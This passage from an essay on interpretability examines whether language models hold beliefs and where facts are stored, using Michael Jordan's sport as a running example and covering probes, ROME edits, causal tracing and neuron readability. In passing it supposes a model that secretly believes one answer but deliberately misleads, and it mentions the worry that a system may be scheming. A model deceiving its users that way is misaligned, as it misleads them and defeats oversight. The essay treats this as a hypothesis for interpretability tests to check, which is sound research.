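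The belief also needs a goal to act on. Chalmers relies on a principle that connects the two: a system desires something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Applied to the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a full explanation might read:

- Belief: the model believes that Jordan played basketball, and this belief is active.
- Understanding: the model represents "basketball" as the word that would complete the sentence truthfully.
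- Goal: the model aims to complete the sentence truthfully, and no other goal outweighs this one.
- Action: the model produces the word that it represents as achieving its goal.
- Conclusion: the model says "basketball".

The conclusion no longer follows without the goal. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that true beliefs would help both a model that wants to tell the truth and one that wants to deceive, although the two would behave quite differently. A model writing a story in which Michael Jordan plays hockey may have the same belief about the real man and still write "hockey".

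Truth may be the wrong goal for a model trained only to predict text. Such a model should continue "Many people wrongly think that Michael Jordan played" with a sport he did not play. Its belief about Jordan helps explain this answer only when combined with a premise about what people tend to write. Chalmers calls it tricky to say whether the attitudes of such models are mainly about words or also about the world. The explanation also yields only the model's top answer, not the probability the model gives it.

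Researchers who explain an answer by citing a basketball component in the vector at "Jordan" don't need to assume anything about the model's goals. They need only assumptions about the network, which they can check one at a time. The explanation by belief covers more cases, including reworded or translated questions, but its premises are harder to establish separately. If the only evidence for the goal is the answer, researchers can always choose a goal that makes the answer follow. Research on goals is also less advanced. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, find few attempts to identify desires in language models by looking for internal states that play the role of a desire.

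### Tacit knowledge

Nobody writes the sentence "Michael Jordan played basketball" into a network's weights, so we need to explain what it means for the network to contain that fact. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) does this using the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge, which falls between two simpler ideas.

The stronger idea is explicit knowledge of a rule, as when a program looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and answers "Paris". The weaker idea is conformity, which requires only that the behaviour match the rule. A network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs may conform both to the rule that cats have pointy ears and to the rule that cats have slitted pupils. Testing it on photographs of floppy-eared animals with slitted pupils could show which rule fits its behaviour better, but not what inside the network produces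 that behaviour. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it contains a structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour, even though the rule is not written down anywhere in the system.

Davies sets three conditions. Budding illustrates them with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs have meanings. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" both concern the same fact.
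- Causal systematicity: where several input-output pairs share a pattern, one internal mechanism is responsible for all of them. Every prompt about the Eiffel Tower goes through the same mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs that belong together share some physical property, such as a pattern of activation, and this property engages the common mechanism. ("Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.)

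A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give all the same answers without being causally systematic. An intervention would tell the two kinds of network apart, because changing a common mechanism changes the answer to every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, whereas changing one memorised route affects one sentence. Interventions also answer W. V. Quine's 1970 challenge to the idea that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. He asked how anyone could tell which of the many sets of rules that fit a speaker's behaviour actually guides it.

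Davies denied that networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge, because he thought they failed the third condition. Such a network represents "coffee" by a slightly different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". If no pattern is common to all inputs about coffee, those inputs may not all engage the same mechanism. Budding replies that the condition is too strict, and that inputs with similar meanings need only lie close together in the vector space. On this view, a language model's embedding layer groups similar inputs well enough for later layers to process them in the same way.

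Budding concedes too much in one respect, but the embedding layer is still a weak basis for this reply. In a transformer, the token "coffee" usually starts with the same embedding in both phrases, and only the later layers make the vectors differ. Two prompts that both use the name "Michael Jordan" therefore share an exact property at the input, as Davies required. But other prompts may call him "MJ" or "the most famous Chicago Bull". The embedding layer processes tokens one at a time, so it cannot link these phrases to the same man, and later layers have to do so. Similar vectors also do not guarantee a common mechanism. Jordan and his teammate Scottie Pippen probably have similar vectors, yet a model has to give them different birthplaces.

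The case therefore depends mostly on interventions. Budding relies on experiments in which researchers edited one fact in a model, and the change mostly carried over to paraphrases without affecting unrelated facts. Budding calls this evidence preliminary because the edits did not always generalise and a fact may be spread over several layers.

If the conditions hold, they support explanations that cite a stored fact. Beckmann's idealised Jordan neuron would be a perfect causal common factor for questions about Jordan's sport, however they are worded. A mechanism can encode the whole fact and still be causally systematic, because causal systematicity depends on how many inputs the mechanism serves. It also depends on which pattern is being explained. The Jordan neuron is not a common factor for questions about athletes in general, but an attention head that copies any athlete's sport to the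 end of the prompt could be one.

Unlike the representational standard, Davies's account does not require the common mechanism to have a describable meaning of its own. Someone could show that one mechanism handles every question about Jordan's sport without showing that any state in it represents basketball.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

Economists can measure how strongly people believe something by offering them bets, but a language model cannot receive the winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to produce its output. They propose four conditions for such a representation, each of which it can meet to varying degrees.

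*Accuracy* requires the tags to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can only test this on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that distinguished true from false sentences in data without negations. On a set of common facts, adding sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" reduced accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

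*Coherence* requires the tags to be consistent with one another, to stay the same when a statement is rephrased, and to extend to logical combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test this without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's confidence that it is even and its confidence that it is odd should add up to one. Coherence is too weak on its own, since a tag that tracked "most Westerners believe this" would pass many of the same tests.

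*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works for cities, numbers and athletes. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is pragmatic. A model could keep track of truth differently for every subject, but then researchers could not decode what it believes about a new one. The evidence for uniformity is mixed. Friedman and Duede describe later work that found two directions in activation space, one that tracks truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence contains a negation.

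*Use* requires the model to rely on the tags as one would rely on beliefs. Suppose someone who wants to save money asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or one for $75. If researchers push the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, the model should recommend the $75 one "because it is cheaper", which is sensible reasoning from a false belief.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions with linear probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Training the probes on diverse data produced directions that worked across subjects. The results were especially encouraging in attention heads.

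However, the basketball component at "Jordan" helps the model retrieve a word, while a truth tag marks a finished sentence as true or false. A model might complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" by copying the component to the end of the prompt, without tagging anything as true. The tag would still be real, and might well determine the model's answer to "True or false: Michael Jordan played basketball", but it would play no part in explaining the completion. To explain the completion by a belief in this sense, researchers would have to show that changing the tag changes the completion, which evidence from true-or-false questions does not establish.

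The vector at "Jordan" could meet Yetman's conditions for representing his sport even if the model had no uniform way of marking truth. An explanation that cites the vector would then meet the representational standard without attributing any belief to the model.

### Storing "p or q" or inferring it

Chalmers notes that a thought log could never be complete. Anyone who believes a proposition *p* arguably also has the dispositional belief "*p* or *q*" for every other proposition *q*, so the list would be infinite. In a LessWrong thread in *eggsyntax's Shortform*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that this reveals a flaw in the notion of dispositional belief, because the notion ignores how much computation a system needs to make a belief active.

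Let *p* be "Michael Jordan played basketball" and *q* be "Michael Jordan played the cello", and suppose we ask two networks whether "*p* or *q*" is true. Network A has a stored entry for this exact disjunction and looks it up. Network B has an entry only for *p*, so it looks that up and uses a general circuit for "or" to work out that the disjunction is true. Both networks answer yes, and a log of dispositional beliefs lists "*p* or *q*" for both. Bushnaq objects that the log omits this difference, which matters for predicting what the networks will do in other situations.

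A long enough log might still distinguish the networks in this simple case. If A has no circuit for "or", it will fail on "basketball or the harp", which B can answer. The objection is stronger if A also has an entry for *p* and a circuit for "or", but still uses its separate entry for "basketball or the cello". The two networks then give the same answer to every question. But if a researcher edits the entry for *p* in both networks so that they answer no when asked whether Jordan played basketball, B will also answer no to "basketball or the cello", while A will still answer yes. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the original logs, which were identical.

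One repair would be to count something as a belief only if the network can activate it using less than some fixed amount of computation. Bushnaq considered this but was unenthusiastic, because he did not see what the term "dispositional attitude" would then add to a description in terms of circuits.

Other participants were more sympathetic to Chalmers. Lewis Smith agreed that the details had problems, but thought Chalmers had identified an important gap, which is that nobody knows how a description of circuits relates to the claims people most want to rule out, such as that a system is scheming against them. A commenter called cubefox argued that propositions matter because people describe their own knowledge in terms of beliefs and communicate by making statements. In reply, eggsyntax doubted that propositions are the natural units even of human thought, much of which consists of sensations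 and images, but agreed that they are a more useful language for interpreting models than lists of numbers. Another commenter, Noosphere89, suggested that believing *p* and believing things that imply *p* have the same results for an omniscient observer, but not for anyone else. Networks A and B give the same results only as long as nobody changes the weights.

In his paper, Chalmers also suggests restricting the log to occurrent attitudes, which could form part of a reply. When B answers the question, *p* becomes active before "*p* or *q*", whereas A can go straight to "*p* or *q*". A log that also recorded reasons would link B's two entries and leave A's entry unlinked. Either change would distinguish the networks. But filling in the links would require tracing how each network reached its answer, which is the circuit analysis that Bushnaq wanted.

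The example therefore limits what an explanation may cite. Before anyone asks B about the cello, no part of it holds "*p* or *q*", so an explanation of its answer should cite the entry for *p* and the circuit for "or". The example does not support the reductive standard, because the description Bushnaq prefers includes a lookup for *p*, and that lookup encodes *p*. He objects that a list of beliefs leaves out which ones the network stores and which it infers.

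### More than one set of beliefs fits the evidence

Even a log restricted to stored beliefs might not have a single correct version. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) revives Quine and Davidson's argument for this. According to interpretivism, which Davidson held, a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. But several incompatible sets may do this equally well, in which case the log would depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

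Rival explanations like these are easy to construct because explaining an answer by a belief also requires an assumption about the model's goal. A model that answers "basketball" may believe that Jordan played basketball and want to tell the truth. Or it may believe that he played baseball, want to mislead people, and have picked "basketball" as a plausible falsehood. Reversing the beliefs and the goals together can make the second interpretation fit any number of answers.

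*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* offers two solutions, rejecting interpretivism or justifying constraints strict enough to leave one interpretation. Wilder takes the second in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, arguing that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. To be useful, an attribution has to start from what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances, even though neither people nor models fully meet that standard. This standard counts against the misleading model, whose belief about baseball goes against nearly everything in its training data.

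Internal evidence narrows the choice further. If the model believed that Jordan played baseball and was concealing it, one would expect a baseball component at "Jordan" and a later step that replaces baseball with basketball, and researchers could look for both. Here the representational standard has an advantage over interpreting behaviour alone, because it requires an internal state and not just a pattern in the answers.

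This test does not rule out every rival interpretation. Friedman and Duede note that a probe for truth may instead detect what most people believe, because the two coincide on most datasets. The choice of concepts can also matter a great deal. In a network trained on the board game Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours".

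Friedman and Duede also ask whether a model believes a proposition or merely accepts it. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they take accepting a proposition to mean treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer, for example, can accept a client's innocence in court while privately doubting it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. An accepted proposition may still pass most of the tests for belief, because it can also guide outputs, occur across many subjects and be fairly coherent. Friedman and Duede conclude that probes alone are too coarse to distinguish the two, and that researchers need to observe models in many settings, varying the evidence and the stakes separately.

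Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, provide experimental evidence of this kind of ambiguity. They define the mass of an answer *a* to a question *q* as the total probability of all the texts *y* with which the model might give that answer:

*m*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *q*), summed over every text *y* that gives the answer *a*

Thus "basketball" and "He played basketball" both add to the mass of the same answer. Yu and colleagues suspected that probes for correctness mostly detect this mass. They trained probes on pairs of answers, always labelling the correct one as correct but varying which one the model preferred. Probes trained on pairs where the model preferred the correct answer chose correct answers on new questions more often than a baseline that picks the text with the highest average log-probability, but probes trained on pairs where it preferred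 the wrong answer did worse than the baseline. In another test, they trained probes to pick the answer with more mass, using only pairs of wrong answers. These probes still beat the baseline on two of the three sets of questions.

Interventions showed the same pattern. In one 4-billion-parameter model, Yu and colleagues added a fixed vector designed to promote correct answers. The vector promoted whichever answer the model already favoured, even when that answer was wrong.

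These results undermine the claim that such directions represent correctness. They are less damaging to the claim that the directions represent belief, because a belief can be false, and the answer a model favours on a factual question is a reasonable guide to what it believes. But the state may be only an inclination to give a certain answer, which would be less interesting. Saying that the model answers "basketball" because it is inclined to would be hardly better than the doctor's explanation of opium.

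The story about Jordan the hockey player could separate the two interpretations. While writing it, the model is inclined to write "hockey", but its belief about the real Jordan should not change. If the state follows the story, it is probably an inclination to produce certain words. It is a better candidate for a belief if it still favours basketball for the real Jordan and the model returns to that answer when someone asks about him.

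## What experiments on located facts show

An explanation of the Jordan answer might locate the fact in a neuron, a layer or a vector. Researchers have been testing such claims since 2021, mostly by switching off, restoring or rewriting the supposed location. Many of these interventions change the answer as intended, but a part of a network can control an answer without holding the fact.

### Finding a fact and rewriting it

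Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for single neurons responsible for single facts. They used BERT, which fills in blanks, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" with the answer left out. For each MLP neuron, they raised the activation gradually from zero to its normal value *w* and added up the effect on the probability *P* of the right answer:

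score = *w* ∫₀¹ *P*′(*αw*) d*α* = *P*(*w*) − *P*(0)

The score is therefore how much the neuron adds to the probability of the right answer, with everything else unchanged. Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that scored highly for most wordings of the same fact, because a neuron that scores highly for only one wording probably reflects the words more than the fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of about 37,000. The number is low partly because they adjusted the cutoff for each relation until the average fell between two and five.

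Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. The drop is weak evidence, because the method selects neurons for almost exactly this effect. A test on text from the web is more informative. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the (hidden) answer, but only 0.019 on those that mentioned the subject alone. The neurons for Ireland and Dublin responded strongly to sentences calling Dublin the capital, and much less to a sentence recommending the city to tourists. They might still be neurons that promote "Dublin" whenever BERT is about to produce it. Most of them were in the top layers, at the position of the blank, where one would expect such neurons.

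Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts. They subtracted the vector for the old answer from the outgoing weights of the selected neurons and added eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for whole layers instead, using a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

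- In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
- In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one saved activation back. If "Seattle" recovers, that activation carries information the answer depends on.

Over 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the contributions of the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the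 subject's name. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could store any fact.

To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites a fact in one MLP layer. ROME treats the layer's second matrix *W* as a lookup table. The neuron values for "Space Needle" are the key *k*, and the vector that *W* produces from them is the stored value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing it takes the Space Needle to be. It then replaces *W* with

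*W* + (*v* − *Wk*) (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

where *C* summarises the neuron values that occur in ordinary text. If we multiply the new matrix by *k*, the last two factors cancel and the result is exactly *v*. Other keys should change as little as possible. In the simplest case, where *C* is the identity matrix, a key at right angles to *k* keeps its old value unchanged.

On a standard set of 10,000 questions, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. The layer can therefore work as a lookup table. But ROME searches for a *v* that produces the new answer, so the edit adds an entry for the new fact by design. Its success doesn't establish that the original fact was stored as the same kind of entry or in the same layer.

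### Whether the edited place held the fact

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, editing each one at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

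Edits succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, and that an edit in one layer can override what the model has accumulated in others.

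This partly fits the conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. It also means that a successful edit shows where researchers can change the answer, which may not be where the answer came from. Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where activations carry the information. In their view, researchers use tracing and editing to answer different questions, so editing can't confirm what tracing found. The same caution applies to Budding's evidence that facts have a common causal mechanism, because it also came from edits. An edit that carries over to paraphrases may have created a common mechanism that wasn't there before.

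Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, doubted that the edited parts contain knowledge. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar, using pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses", and it worked just as well as it had for facts. The method found the same BERT neuron for every pair with "these" or "those", and switching it off made plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that tends to occur with plural nouns but can be used with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words occur together, and not only a rule of grammar. Editing such neurons flipped at most 5.2 per cent of the model's grammatical decisions.

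Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME's edits carried over to reversed questions and synonyms. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Over many such edits in GPT-2, the model's answers matched the edit at least 96 per cent of the time on the direct question and about 24 per cent of the time on the reversed one. In Llama 2 7B, the figure for the reversed question was about 34 per cent. When the researchers changed the model's answer to who treats a toothache from "dentist" to "lawyer", it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They concluded that MLP layers store patterns of which words to produce, and that these patterns are not knowledge.

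The reversed question is a harsh test, because Rome remains the capital of Italy after the edit, so "Italy" is still a reasonable answer. A model could also store the two directions of a fact separately. The synonym test is fairer, and ROME did only moderately well on it. When an edit gave someone a new field of work, the model named the matching occupation in 52 to 58 per cent of cases. Even so, a narrow edit is poor evidence that the knowledge it replaced was equally narrow. The model's original knowledge about toothache may be spread over several routes, and the edit may have overridden only the one the test prompt used.

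An answer can also disappear while the fact remains. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Several routes to the same word

Even when the vector at "Jordan" contains the sport, it may account for only part of the answer. Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda measured the parts separately in *Summing Up the Facts*, mainly in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Every head and MLP layer adds to the residual stream, and the step from the final vector to the word scores is nearly linear, so they could divide the score for "basketball" among the heads and layers. They then divided each head's share among the earlier tokens it drew on.

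They found four kinds of component that contribute to the answer. *Subject heads* attend to the name and copy out facts about that person. *Relation heads* attend to words such as "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports, whoever the subject is. *Mixed heads* do both. The MLP layers raise the scores of many possible answers. None of these is reliable alone, but they all raise the score of the right answer.

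Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subject heads add 3 points each to "basketball", "NBA" and "Chicago", and the relation heads add 3 points each to "basketball", "football" and "tennis". If these five words are the only options, either group alone gives "basketball" a probability of about 32 per cent, the same as two other words. Together they give "basketball" 6 points and each of the other words 3, which softmax converts to a probability of about 83 per cent for "basketball".

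An explanation that cites only the basketball component at "Jordan" therefore needs a further assumption about what the relation heads add. It can still meet the representational standard if researchers state that assumption, but they would be wrong to say that the component alone makes "basketball" the top answer.

The subject heads also provide some of the best evidence that the component is more than a tendency to give a certain answer. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject heads still extract "basketball", so the information is present and the model copies it even though the prompt asks for a country.

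Additive recall only partly meets the reductive standard. A relation head that promotes every sport is an acceptable part of the explanation because it doesn't encode that Jordan plays basketball. But the subject heads read from a vector at "Jordan" that already contains the sport. Adding the contributions explains how the model arrives at the right word, but it doesn't explain how the sport got into that vector.

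The model might also reach the right word without recalling anything. Asked where Astrid Lindgren was born, it could answer "Sweden" because it learned this about her or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, separated these cases by testing whether the model was completing a fact at all, whether it gave the same answer to different wordings, and whether a superficial cue could explain the answer. To find answers based on cues, they used invented people. A model cannot have learned where a nonexistent person was born, so if it confidently answers "South Korea" for someone with a Korean-sounding name, it must be using the name. For examples of real recall, they chose facts without such cues about subjects with popular Wikipedia pages.

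They also inspected the 1,209 prompts behind Meng and colleagues' conclusions about GPT-2. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on cues, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised the fact. The prompts come from a collection that Geva and colleagues also used, so much of the early evidence about fact recall may reflect something other than recall.

When Saynova and colleagues repeated the tracing on sorted prompts, the middle MLP layers were important for real recall, as Meng and colleagues had said. The late MLP layers at the last token were critical for guesses and for answers based on cues. The middle layers also mattered for ordinary text that stated no fact, so their importance in a trace does not by itself show that the model is recalling a fact.

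Answers based on cues can mislead under both standards. Someone using the representational standard might see "Sweden" and wrongly conclude that the model stores a fact about Lindgren. Someone using the reductive standard could succeed too easily. Perhaps "Astrid" and "Lindgren" each make "Sweden" somewhat more likely, though neither settles where anyone was born. An explanation based on the two names would then derive the answer from parts that do not encode the fact, but only because the model never recalled the fact. Tests of the reductive standard should therefore use facts that cannot be guessed from cues. An athlete's sport is a reasonable choice if the name gives no hint of it.

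### From Dallas to Austin

Some facts are more promising for the reductive standard because the model has to derive them from other facts. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first identify the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used learned features, the kind of unit *Circuit Tracing* had used for Michael Jordan, to trace how a model answered this question. They found separate groups of features for the two steps.

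Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the study on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of learned features. This avoids one source of error, because learned features come from a second network that only approximates the model. For the Dallas question, an automatic method found 257 neurons that contributed substantially to the model's top answers. Arora and colleagues then picked 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found.

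Each group was tested by multiplying its activations by a constant and observing the model's answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name another state's capital. Scaling changed the top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups; the exception was the "state" group. On most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

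The circuit is still incomplete. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they concede that a reasonably full circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. But the interventions are good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step in getting from Dallas to Austin. The explanation comes close to meeting the reductive standard for the combined fact that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, because one part links Dallas to Texas, another links Texas to Austin, and neither contains the combined fact.

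But the two links are themselves facts, and the circuit doesn't explain how the model gets from "Dallas" to Texas any more than the earlier tracing explained how it gets from "Michael Jordan" to basketball. The reductive standard is much easier to meet for a fact that the model infers from other facts than for the facts that the inference starts from.

### Whether single neurons are readable

Arora and colleagues' results contributed to a wider change of opinion about neurons. Most researchers had turned to learned features because they believed that superposition makes individual neurons unreadable. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, disputed this in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, but calls the essay a working hypothesis. It revisits a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media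 Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both. On this view, researchers mistook an unfamiliar category for a random mixture. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When they examined facts directly, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

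One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both when the text calls for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it calls for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is easy to interpret, but it encodes neither fact, because nothing about it determines which John the text is about. An explanation of either fact could cite it without breaking the reductive standard. The example also shows the risk of naming a part after the first fact it seems to serve, since a researcher who had tested only prompts about the Bible might have called this one the neuron for the author of the fourth Gospel.

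*Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts at Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which argues that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the paper's sparsity figures come from a single model. In that model, keeping only the most active 8 per cent of the neurons in the parts of the network chosen for each token made predictions just 2.9 per cent worse.

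inneratom-ai allowed the same loss in 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38 per cent in the smallest model to 22 per cent in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Individual neurons may well be readable even if an explanation that lists all the active ones gets longer as models grow.

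If most neurons are readable, researchers can describe the parts of a lookup without first training another network to find them. This helps under either standard but doesn't decide between them. The neurons that respond to Jordan's name might each represent something broader than his sport and together add up to basketball, or some of them might detect Jordan and add basketball, as in Beckmann's idealised case. Both possibilities fit Shone and Dunlap's finding that the neurons represent related concepts. To find out which is right, someone would have to derive the sports of particular people from the neurons, as researchers at Google DeepMind tried to do for athletes.

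### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even if a circuit has readable parts and every intervention on it has the expected effect, other explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check the alternatives exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

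There is more than one way to compute the XOR of *A* and *B* from simpler steps. One method checks whether at least one input is 1 and the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only *A* is 1 or only *B* is 1.

| *A* | *B* | At least one | Not both | Only *A* | Only *B* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
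| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Interventions on the network did not reveal which of the two methods it uses, even though the methods reach the same outputs through different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues matched each step to a group of neurons, changed the step and the neurons in corresponding ways, and checked that the outputs still agreed. Both methods passed this test perfectly, and together they could be matched to the network in 159 different ways.

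They also worked in the opposite direction, looking for pieces of the network that could compute XOR with everything else removed, and found 85 such circuits. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

In these tiny networks, the number of explanations rose steeply with network size but fell as Méloux and colleagues trained a network on more functions at once, up to about four. Language models are much larger but also perform many more tasks, so they could have more explanations or fewer. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Hochman and colleagues' finding that most facts have a second sufficient set of layers suggests that language models have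 some of the same redundancy.

Part of the problem is that removing everything outside a circuit only tests whether the circuit can do the job alone, and it may pass even if the network normally does the job another way. As one remedy, Méloux and colleagues discuss requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including a causal reason for leaving parts out. They also discuss accepting several explanations, as long as each one lets researchers predict and control the behaviour well enough for its purpose.

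Incompatible explanations can therefore both meet the representational standard. If one researcher derives "basketball" from a state in one set of layers and another derives it from a state in a different set, both derivations may be valid, and both states may pass the tests for representing Jordan's sport. The standard then supports the claim that each state is enough to produce the answer under the stated assumptions, but not that either is the one place where the model stores the fact, or the state it used on this occasion. To establish that the model used a particular state, researchers would have to show that the state contributes in an ordinary run, with the other candidate states left in place.

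The reductive standard would not remove the ambiguity, because both methods meet it and the tests still could not distinguish between them. One method computes XOR from "at least one" and "not both", and the other from "only *A*" and "only *B*". None of these steps computes XOR by itself, so both methods derive the function from parts that do not already contain it, as the standard requires for facts.

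## An attempt to trace a fact lookup neuron by neuron

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is the most direct attempt to explain how a language model looks up a fact. The team studied how the neurons of Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, turn an athlete's name into the sport they play. They found the layers where most of this happens and ruled out the simplest mechanism, but they could not explain how the neurons do it.

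Their goal was close to the reductive standard. They wanted to know how the weights carry out the lookup, but they would have counted one neuron per athlete as an interpretable answer, which would not meet that standard. They did not expect to find a neuron for each athlete, since superposition lets a model store more facts.

### From the whole model to five layers

The Google DeepMind team chose athletes because many of them play the same few sports, which gave the team plenty of examples of each answer. Each prompt began with "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" and continued with a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The possible answers were baseball, basketball and American football, so the golf example did not favour any of them. From several thousand athletes, the team kept about 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent.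 Some of these answers could still be lucky guesses, though the threshold excludes cases where the model was unsure.

The researchers then worked backwards from the answer. They patched one component at a time with its output from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, changing only its direct effect on the final word scores. Few components had much effect. The attention heads that did mostly attended to the last token of the name, which suggested that the sport was already represented there. The most influential head, head 20 in layer 16, also supplied much of what the other heads copied.

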